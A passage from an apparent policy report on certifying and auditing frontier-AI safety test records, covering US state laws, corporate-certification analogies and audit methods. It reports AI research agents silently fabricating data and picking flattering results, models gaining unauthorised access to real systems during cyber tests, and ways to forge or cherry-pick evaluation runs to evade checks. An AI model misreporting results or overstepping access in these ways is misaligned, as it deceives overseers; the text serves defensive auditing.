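The bill set no explicit standard of inquiry, but this last requirement would have forced an officer who had read only one slide deck to admit it in writing.

The penalties were weaker. After the August changes, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty from a developer only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a $100 million training run. If the attorney general had discovered a false statement about checkpoint A before anyone was hurt, the main remedy would have been a court order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

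### Present American law

None of the three state laws that followed requires an officer of the developer to sign a statement about a model test. They ban false statements instead. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were "reasonable under the circumstances".

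The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's act use almost the same words. Both also require large developers to give the state the names of three contacts, who answer inquiries but don't vouch for anything.

According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the RAISE Act banned only "knowingly" false statements and omissions. The state would have had to prove what the company knew. Under the present wording, a dispute would more likely be about whether the company's belief was reasonable. If a developer published a score of 25% for checkpoint A without looking at the five results, it would struggle to defend the number as reasonable, even if nobody meant to deceive. The clause therefore creates some duty to check, but doesn't require any particular person to do it.

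*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that such a ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The objection is probably right about interviews and blog posts, where companies can safely say nothing. It matters less for the reports that accompany new models, because the laws require large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results.

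The bans are also hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030, but amendments removed them, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

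#### Auditors' signatures

From 2028, Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the annual audit report, "certifying the results of the audit". It requires no signature from the company. Under the March 2026 text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), each auditor signs and dates a statement certifying only that the audit "was completed". An auditor could truthfully sign that statement after a very poor audit. The text separately bans knowing misrepresentations in the report.

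The pending federal FRONTIER Act would require much more. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the lead partner of the licensed verification organisation must certify that the assessment report is accurate and omits no material information. The partner must also certify that the organisation was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the regulations. The certificate does not include the qualifier "to my knowledge". If the developer has restricted the verifier's access, the report must describe the restriction.

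The bill's sanctions are weaker than this wording suggests. It bans only *knowing* misrepresentations by the verifier, though a verifier that breaks the rules could lose its licence. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A verifier that carelessly missed a deleted run would therefore be unlikely to have to pay the victims.

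The bill's reporting and verification sections don't require an officer of the developer to sign anything. Instead, an outsider would certify that nothing is missing, though an outsider is less likely than an officer to know whether that is true.

| Regime | Developer's officer | Auditor or verifier | Developer's false statements | Maximum civil penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | CTO or above | Lead auditor | No explicit knowledge standard for the signed statement | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there was harm or imminent risk |
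| California SB 53 | None | None | Banned unless in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act | None | Lead auditor, from 2028 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | None | Lead auditor; for the largest developers, also the verifier's lead partner | "Knowingly" inaccurate statements in transparency reports banned | $1 million per violation per day |

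The state penalties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's sales. The first part of the ban covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large ones.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A dispute about OpenAI shows how hard it is to test a vague statement against a definite commitment. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that SB 53 requires. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each category.

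The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its other policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It called that policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results can't fill the gap.

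The published reports don't show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. If it did but left them out, the question is whether its reports summarised the results as SB 53 requires. If it didn't, it is hard to see how it followed its framework. OpenAI could have called itself "confident" in either case. If its lawyers had a sensible argument, the good-faith exception would probably protect that statement even if a court later disagreed with it.

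OpenAI could have signed a statement that it had given Astra a particular loss-of-control tier on a particular date. The statement would have been either true or false, and it would not have revealed anything dangerous.

### Approval inside the company

Europe relies on internal responsibility too. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, and who assures the board or a similar body that the measures are adequate. The chapter doesn't require a named officer to certify a test record. The fine for misleading the AI Office falls on the company and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

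Developers' policies often name who makes safety decisions about a model. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model might have reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 left release decisions to the company's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group.

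These are approvals, which record a decision. A chief executive who approves the release of B after reading a summary of the hacking test has accepted the risk, but hasn't stated that the summary is true. The approval is still genuine even if the summary left out a run. A developer should keep both the approval and a signed statement that the summary is true, and the same person can sign both.

### Company accounts and factory emissions

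Two older American laws show how requiring a signature can oblige the signer to find out whether a statement is true. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify, for every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission.

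"Based on their knowledge" would be a large loophole if the officers did not also have to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches the officers, and have evaluated whether the controls work. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving managers or employees with a significant role in them. An officer who arranged not to hear bad news would therefore be signing a false statement about the controls.

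Section 906 adds a separate certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements can face a fine of $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the act was wilful.

The Clean Air Act is a closer match for model testing, because a factory often measures its own emissions and reports the results. Under the federal permit rules, a "responsible official" certifies that the report is "true, accurate, and complete", based on "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". In a corporation, this official is normally a president, vice-president or someone with similar powers. A plant manager can sign instead if the plant is large enough or the regulator has agreed. Anyone who knowingly makes a false certification can go to prison for up to two years.

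At least once a year, the official must also state whether the factory met each condition of the permit and how it determined this. A similar certificate for OpenAI's framework would have had an entry for Astra's loss-of-control tier, and someone would have had to fill it in or explain why it was empty.

Someone still has to read such forms. In 2005, the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency listed the annual compliance certifications as one of five concerns about the permit programme.

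### Whether certification changed reporting

The effect of signatures is hard to isolate because Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors and tightened many other rules. Some researchers have instead studied an earlier order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June 2002, a month before the act, the agency told the chief executives and finance chiefs of about 950 large companies to swear to their recent reports, in most cases by 14 August.

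Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined the 42 banking groups covered by the order. Shares in the groups that certified before the deadline rose more than market movements would predict. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied a broader group and found no significant reaction, perhaps because investors already knew which companies had doubtful accounts. Both studies measured what investors believed, which is only indirect evidence of whether companies reported more honestly.

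*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) compared companies' accounts from before and after the act. It looked at accruals, which are estimates that managers can adjust to make profits look better. After the act, companies used these estimates less to raise their profits, and they recorded losses more quickly than gains. Officers worried about their signatures would be expected to report this way, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the signatures from that of the rest of the act or the public anger over Enron.

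Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied the years 1987 to 2005 in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. They found that manipulation through accruals fell after 2002, while manipulation through real business decisions rose. Managers could, for example, cut research spending or offer discounts to bring sales forward. The resulting accounts were accurate, so an officer could certify them safely.

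A developer could respond to the sample attestation in the same way, because it covers only checkpoint A. The developer could try the 200 tasks repeatedly on a checkpoint saved an hour earlier, choose the settings that gave the lowest score, and then run the official test on A with them, and every sentence in the attestation would still be true. A better version would cover every checkpoint from the same training run and list all the tests done on them.

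Experiments with ordinary people suggest that a declaration does little when nothing else changes. In *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (2017), Kettle and colleagues tested short messages in Guatemala's online tax system on 627,242 taxpayers. Some had to declare before filing that they would be honest, and others saw a warning about penalties. None of the messages changed the average amount of tax declared.

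Moving the signature doesn't seem to help either. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Kristal and colleagues (2020) found no such effect in six studies, including a direct replication with 1,235 people, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021. A company officer has more to lose than these participants, so the results may not fully apply. But they suggest that any benefit will come from the inquiry and the penalty, and that the wording of a pledge matters much less.

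#### The HealthSouth trial

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under Sarbanes-Oxley. His company, the Alabama hospital company HealthSouth, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. The defence argued that these subordinates had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005, a jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts.

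The verdict showed how hard it can be to prove that a signer knew the accounts were false, even with several insiders as witnesses. But the certificate had already affected Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, who testified that he at first refused to sign in August 2002 because the accounts were false, then gave in. Smith later went to the authorities and served time in prison. In 2009, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered Scrushy to pay HealthSouth's shareholders about $2.9 billion.

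This is a reason to hold AI developers to a reasonable-inquiry standard backed by civil penalties. Prosecutors would then need to prove knowledge only in the worst cases.

### Routine signatures and powerless signers

Critics of certification say that people soon sign without thinking. The SEC prescribes the wording of the Section 302 certificate, so thousands of companies file nearly identical text every quarter. If an AI developer releases a model every few weeks, an assistant could easily end up just changing the model's name on the form and sending it to the CTO to sign.

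The best protection is to require the signed statement to include facts that change each time. The CTO can't reuse last month's root hash, number of runs or list of exceptions, and an auditor can compare these with the files. SB 1047 would have required signers to describe what they had reviewed, which would also have helped if somebody at the attorney general's office compared each year's description with the last.

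A more serious criticism is that the person who signs may have no power. A company could appoint a "head of evaluation assurance", give that person no say over releases, and have them sign everything. If a statement proved false, the company could dismiss that person, and the executives who set the release date would have signed nothing. Supporting statements can also shift blame onto people with little power, because the most junior staff make the most specific claims, which are the easiest to prove wrong.

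Lawmakers can limit this by specifying the signer's rank, as SB 1047 and the Clean Air Act rules do. The Illinois act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to implement its safety duties. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to share each report with officers and directors quarterly, but not with anyone the report accuses. If an employee used the channel to report a deleted run, the CTO could not plausibly claim ignorance afterwards.

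New York may be able to add an officer's signature without a new law. The amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and lets it decide the form and contents of the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The department's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers already require signatures. Each year, a company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security sign either a certificate that the company materially complied or an acknowledgment that it did not. The acknowledgment lets an honest executive sign even when the company has failed to comply. The department's power under the RAISE Act may not extend to certificates about model tests, and a developer might challenge such a rule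 in court.

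## How records can be fabricated or selectively kept

Suppose an employee of the developer never runs the hacking test, types "50, 48, 53, 51 and 49" into a results file and writes some transcripts to match. The company hashes the file, gets a timestamp, sends the hash to several witnesses and has an unsuspecting officer sign a statement. When the auditor arrives two years later, every hash matches and every signature is valid. These checks prove that the record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but they can't prove that it was true or complete to begin with.

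### Four failures

A record can fail in four main ways, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others.

| Failure | In the example | Safeguards that catch it | Safeguards that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the record later | Run 2 drops from 58 to 27 a year after the test | A hash that outsiders received on the day | A hash chain that only the developer holds |
| Someone invents the record at the outset | The transcripts describe attempts that never took place | Re-computing the model's answers; repeating the test on the stored weights | Hashes, timestamps and witnesses |
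| Someone keeps only the favourable runs | The developer runs the test ten times and keeps the lowest score | A list of runs begun before the results exist; an outsider who starts the test | Hashes; re-computation; a chip's remote attestation of the surviving run |
| Someone tests the wrong model | The harness loads a checkpoint saved a month before A | A hash calculated as the harness loads the weights | A signature on a file that merely says "checkpoint A" |

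An officer's signature catches none of these unless the officer has checked.

Forging 1,000 transcripts by hand would take months, but a language model can write plausible failed attacks quickly. Re-computation is a good defence against this, because when the auditor runs the transcripts through checkpoint A, text that a person or another model wrote will usually get a low probability. A more careful forger would let A attack the practice network and alter only the network's replies, so that attacks that worked appear to fail. A's next words would then be genuine responses to a false reply, and re-computation would not detect the change. To catch this, the auditor would have to send the recorded commands to an archived copy of the network and compare the replies.

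Testing the wrong model is the easiest failure to commit by accident, since it takes only one wrong folder name. Schnabl and colleagues note that their enclave system would also prevent honest mistakes, such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version. Without such a system, the hash has to come from the machine that ran the test, because a hash copied from A's manifest afterwards doesn't show which model the harness loaded. Even an accurate hash helps only if somebody checks it against the released model. LMArena did test the Llama 4 model that Meta entered, but the result misled people who thought it was for the version they could download.

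### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over a start-up called Delve shows how invented evidence might get through an audit. Delve sells software that helps companies collect evidence for security reports such as SOC 2, which large customers often demand before signing a contract. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused it of fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports the allegations that Delve generated fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were shells for foreign certification mills. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the writer also accused Delve of fabricating "evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened".

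Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test each client's controls and issue the final reports. It attributes the similar wording of the reports to standard templates, and describes the ready-made board minutes as starting points for customers to edit. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. Kaushik also apologised for falling short of the company's standard, offered every active customer a free re-audit and halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. The start-up programme Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory. One customer, Wispr Flow, said its internal audit had found gaps between policy and practice.

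A company could hash, timestamp and sign minutes of a meeting that never took place as easily as real ones, and the allegations don't involve a broken hash or a forged signature. The suspicion began when someone leaked a spreadsheet of several hundred reports and told clients that the reports were all identical. An auditor of AI tests can compare transcripts in the same way. Genuine transcripts of 1,000 attempts should differ in length, wording and where the model went wrong. Long identical passages in the model's own text therefore need an explanation. Timestamps also help a little if they show that somebody wrote the conclusions before the test had finished.

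An outside auditor's signature also provides little assurance if the auditor accepts whatever evidence the client's software has prepared. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, points out that companies that relied on certifications may be liable if those certifications are flawed. An AI developer that pays a contractor to assemble its test records could face similar liability, so it should check some of the contractor's evidence against its own machines.

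### Choosing among genuine runs

A developer that wants a lower score doesn't have to invent anything. It can repeat the test and keep the result it likes.

Suppose checkpoint A's true success rate is 30%, and treat the 200 attempts in a run as independent, each with a 30% chance of success. A run then solves 60 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5 tasks.

The chance that a single run solves 53 or fewer, and so falls below the 27% safety line, is about 16%. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is

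1 − 0.842¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. The lowest of ten runs solves about 50 tasks on average, or 25%. The developer could keep that log, delete the other nine and avoid the extra safeguards. At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, a run costs at most $300, so the whole exercise would cost no more than $3,000.

The developer in the example averages five runs, which reduces the effect of luck. If it ran the test only five times and reported every run, the mean would fall below the line only about 2% of the time. But if it ran the test twenty times and kept the lowest five runs, their mean would be about 52 tasks, or 26%.

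These figures probably overstate the spread, because every run uses the same 200 tasks and some are harder than others. In the extreme case, A would always solve the same 60 tasks and never the other 140, so every run would score 60 and selecting one run over another would not change the reported score. The five scores in the example have a standard deviation of only 3.8 tasks. With that spread, one run falls below the line about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten does so about 36% of the time. The lowest of ten then averages 54 tasks, exactly on the line. Five runs are too few to show which spread is right, since five scores would be this close together about 15% of the time even if every task were equally hard.

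The runs may not be independent either. If the practice network is slow one afternoon, A may run out of time on many tasks at once. A developer that noticed this could schedule its official run for a slow afternoon.

Scores vary enough between runs to make selective reporting worthwhile. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. Scores for the same combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Differences can be far larger on single tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, includes an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

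A developer can gain even more by choosing among settings as well as runs. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices. Some combinations showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these results using a method that looked reasonable. Vaccaro points out that each extra configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and that researchers often don't mention the abandoned ones in the published paper.

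### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

There is good evidence that providers have privately tested models on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, where they want high scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the leaderboard's contests from January to March 2025 and identified the providers of the anonymous models. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, the latter shortly before the launch of Llama 4. Another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. A provider could test several variants privately and publish only its preferred variant's score.

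Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained. Instead, they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and employed several of them. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

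The paper also reports simulations of the advantage, but its figures are inconsistent. The summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of this. It argues that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ in ability, which the researchers set arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this fades as new votes arrive. It considers the two scores for the identical copies consistent because their margins of error overlap. It also denies favouring large companies, saying that any provider may test private variants if there is capacity, under a policy it has published since March 2024. LMArena did promise that if a provider had tested more than ten models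 in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is within the margin of error, but a provider that picks its best score benefits from that error. The disagreement is about how much it benefits. LMArena's figure is more informative on this than the simulation, though it comes from the organisation under criticism. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address the possibility that a provider could submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

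LMArena's main defence does not apply to safety tests. People keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the model's true level. Nobody adds attempts to a finished hacking test, so a lucky low score stays in the record until someone repeats the test. LMArena also knew how many variants each company had submitted. When a developer tests its own model, possibly nobody outside the company knows how many times it ran the test.

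LMArena also argues that private tests help providers find their best model. A developer could make a similar argument about safety if it tested ten candidate checkpoints and released the one that scored lowest on hacking. This is a sensible way to choose if the candidates really differ, but the chosen checkpoint's score will understate its hacking ability because it was low partly by luck. The developer should test that checkpoint again and use only the new score to decide on safeguards.

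### Checks for missing runs

To detect missing runs, the auditor needs evidence created before anyone knew the result, or evidence the testers could not edit. Such evidence has four main sources, which work best together.

#### Registering the plan

The developer can publish its test plan before testing, or deposit it with an outsider. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials this way, and psychologists began doing so after many attempts to repeat published studies failed. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had found statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Registered studies since then have tended to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration reduces selective reporting.

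Under Vaccaro's template for AI experiments, researchers report the model version, the full prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, and the rule for excluding refused or malformed answers. For models with public weights, they also report the checkpoint's hash. They must also disclose their trial runs, including how many prompts they tried. For the hacking test, the plan should fix the number of runs, how to combine them, and what counts as a crash. To get full credit under McCaslin and colleagues' checklist, developers must also say whether they registered beforehand how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party.

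The obvious way to cheat is to run the test first and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. After trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models, the researchers registered their method on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. The first qualifying model to appear after that date, Grok 4.20, provided the main test, and five later models served as follow-ups. The researchers therefore couldn't try their method on Grok 4.20 before registering it or choose a more convenient model after seeing the results.

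A developer could register its test plan in advance, naming the training step at which it will save and test the model. But it could still try the test first on a checkpoint from an hour before that step. It could also register several plans and reveal only one, unless each plan goes into a log that outsiders can see.

Plans also change for good reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) is an audit of prediction software. The researchers registered their method and kept every negative result, but they also logged 147 amendments and halted four defective launches. An auditor who finds that many amendments has to read them, paying most attention to those made after the first results came in. If the test was complicated, a plan with no amendments might be more suspicious.

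#### Numbering every run

A master schedule like the one drug laboratories keep is harder to cheat if a server the testers don't control numbers each run before it starts. If the schedule lists runs 1 to 8 and the archive contains only five of them, the auditor can ask about the other three.

The developer may say, perhaps correctly, that those three runs crashed. But testers could also stop a run because they didn't like how it was going. If A has solved 36 of the first 100 tasks, which puts it on course for 72, someone could cut the connection and report a network fault. The record should therefore include partial results from aborted runs. If those runs were consistently doing better than the completed ones, the crashes were probably not accidental.

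Numbering fails completely if someone copies the harness to another machine and removes the step that gets a number for each run. The sequence would then have no gap, because the hidden runs never entered it.

#### Matching runs to computing use

Hidden runs still use chips, so the auditor can look for them by comparing the archive with the company's job lists or with a cloud provider's bills, which the developer would find harder to edit. For example, if the archive contains five runs of the hacking test, which use at most 150 million tokens in total, but the test account used 300 million that week, the archive is missing records of the other usage.

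At a large company, total use is too coarse to reveal an extra test run. If a product answers 100 million requests a day at 1,000 tokens each, it processes 100 billion tokens a day. One run of the hacking test would add at most 30 million tokens, or 0.03%, which nobody would notice in a bill. An engineer could also run the tasks inside a job labelled as training.

Logs of access to the weights may be a better clue. Any machine that tests A must first read A's 300 weight files, 1,500 GB in all, and the storage system can log each read. The auditor could then ask what each machine did after loading A. But a machine that has loaded the weights once can run the test many times, and someone could copy the weights to storage that doesn't log reads.

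#### Having an outsider start the test

An outsider could choose when the test starts, supply tasks the developer has never seen and receive the results directly. The developer then could not rehearse on those exact tasks or secretly repeat the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer cannot run the encrypted test without the auditor, so the auditor knows how many runs there should be.

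The protocol still certifies individual runs. Schnabl and colleagues' small model had scores that differed by a few points on similar machines, which they attribute mainly to random sampling. In an enclave, any of those scores could have come with a valid attestation. If the auditor and developer agreed to repeat the test until they got a score they liked, every attestation would be genuine. The public log would reveal the repeated runs only if it included every completed run and somebody counted the entries.

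The security analysis also leaves out attacks that block communication. A developer that controls the building can switch off a machine partway through a test and blame the power supply. The best response is to agree beforehand that an interrupted run counts as a failed audit unless the outsider accepts the explanation. An outsider who starts the test also has to make sure the developer has loaded checkpoint A, not a version trained to do badly.

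Numbering and a registered plan are the best value for a developer with a small budget, since they cost almost nothing and make honest selection errors easy to spot. They protect much less against someone who is determined to cheat and has access to spare machines. Catching that person takes an outsider, good storage logs or a colleague who reports the cheating.

### Records written by AI agents

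AI agents, as well as people, can now run experiments, choose which results to report and write them up, so a record may be wrong even if nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that automate research. They gave the systems invented pattern-recognition tasks that the underlying models could not have seen in training. Both systems sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the finished paper. Both also tended to select experiments that had scored well on the final test, even when the earlier results were weak, which has the same effect as running a test repeatedly and keeping the best score.

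Neither system looked at the test data while developing its methods, and the researchers found no evidence that either had deliberately chosen a flattering measure of success. The study covered only two systems from 2025, and newer agents may behave better or worse.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect these faults. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. An auditor can therefore learn very little from an agent's polished report about how the agent chose its results, and even the full logs leave many errors undetected.

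If the developer in the example uses an agent to manage the hacking test, it should keep the agent's transcript as well as the 1,000 transcripts from checkpoint A. The agent's transcript might show that it restarted a run because the output looked odd, or left out a file that it couldn't read. The agent should have no more access to the logs than checkpoint A has, and a fixed script should calculate the scores. The agent can still draft the summary, but a person should compare it with the script's output.

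The officer's statement also needs to cover runs by programs. In the sample statement, the CTO declares that "nobody" ran the 200 tasks on checkpoint A at any other time. A CTO might sign that in good faith even if an agent had repeated the test overnight and discarded the result, because no person had done it. Changing "nobody" to "no person or program" would cover that case and give the CTO a reason to ask what the agents had been doing.

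## Checking the record after the fact

An auditor who arrives two years after a test has limited time, so it makes sense to check first whether the developer could have rewritten the transcripts afterward. If so, reading 100 of them closely is of little use.

### Before opening any transcripts

The auditor first asks the developer for the manifests of A and B, the registered test plan and the numbered list of runs. The auditor also asks the witnesses for their own copies of the log's root hashes. The auditor should make these requests before the developer hands over any transcripts. Otherwise, an employee might draw up the run list from whatever files are left, and the list would then match the archive even if some runs were missing.

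A request like this can turn up records that the developer itself had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that AI agents had searched for the transcripts to scan and had missed a set. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling files to share with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because the missed set was not among them.

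The auditor next checks the signatures and timestamps, which software can do in seconds. The auditor should get the public keys from somewhere other than the record, since a forger who replaced the whole record could include a matching key. The dates should show that the plan was timestamped before the first run, that the witnesses received a hash after each run, and that the finished record existed before the developer released B. If the earliest timestamp is from three weeks after the test, the record may still be true, but nobody outside would have noticed an edit made during those weeks.

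The auditor then recalculates the hashes of A's 300 weight files, which takes 12.5 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. They should use their own software on a machine they can watch, because an employee could easily print the expected values without reading the files. If 299 files match and one doesn't, the most likely cause is a disk fault, and hashing a second copy of that file will usually show whether it was.

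### Sampling the transcripts

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 transcripts are false and the auditor picks 100 at random. Each false transcript has a 90% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. That is the chance of having a false transcript on the desk, which is no use unless the auditor recognises it. An auditor who can spot half of the false transcripts they read will catch at least one only 64% of the time, and one who can spot a tenth of them will do so 18% of the time.

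The auditor therefore has good reason to do more than read each sampled transcript. They can run the archived grading script on the saved evidence, which should reproduce the recorded verdict exactly. They can also recompute the model's words on A and replay its commands on an archived practice network.

Twenty false transcripts would not have changed the outcome in the example. The five runs contain 300 successes, and the mean falls below the safety line only if that total falls below 270. To hide the true result, someone would have had to turn at least 31 successes into failures. A random sample of 100 transcripts would include at least one of those 31 about 96% of the time. If the auditor drew all 100 from the recorded failures, where these forgeries would have to be, the chance would rise to 99%. The auditor would also need to check a few successes for cheating by the model.

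The developer mustn't be able to predict which transcripts will be sampled. One simple way to ensure this is to derive the transcript numbers from a public lottery draw held after the developer has handed over the root hash.

Random sampling will almost always miss very rare events. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, and no others as severe.

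Finding the known cases again is a good test of a search, and an auditor could run a similar test by adding falsified transcripts to the archive and counting how many the software finds. But there were only four known cases, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. The search might do worse on an incident that looked quite different. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and it may miss some of the same things they do.

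### Running the test again

If A's weights and the harness still work, the auditor can repeat the hacking test. Suppose a rerun solves 74 of the 200 tasks, and the auditor compares this with run 1, which solved 62. Together the two runs solved 136 of 400, or 34%, so the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√[0.34 × 0.66 × (1/200 + 1/200)] ≈ 0.047.

The rates are 37% and 31%, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors (z = 0.06 ÷ 0.047). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the rerun had solved 84 tasks, z would be about 2.3, which is hard to attribute to chance.

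But run 1 is a lenient choice because it was one of the two highest of the five runs. Comparing the rerun with all five runs is fairer and more precise.

| Rerun result | Compared with run 1 (62 tasks) | Compared with all five runs (mean of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 74 tasks | z ≈ 1.3; chance of a gap this large about 20% | z ≈ 1.95; about 5% |
| 84 tasks | z ≈ 2.3; about 2% | z ≈ 3.3; about 0.1% |

So 74 is borderline, and if scores vary as little as the five recorded ones did, it is more than three standard errors too high. It would be sensible to run the test four more times, which would cost at most $1,200 at the price assumed earlier.

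Reruns are better for correcting a result than for proving misconduct. Suppose the developer secretly ran the test ten times and kept only the lowest score, 50. The auditor runs it five times and gets a mean of 60. The z-score for the gap is only about 1.4, so a single honest run could have scored 50 by chance. But the auditor's mean has a standard error of 2.9 tasks, which puts it about two standard errors above the safety line of 54. The auditor can therefore report that A probably needed the extra safeguards without accusing anyone of deleting runs.

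### Why identical settings give different text

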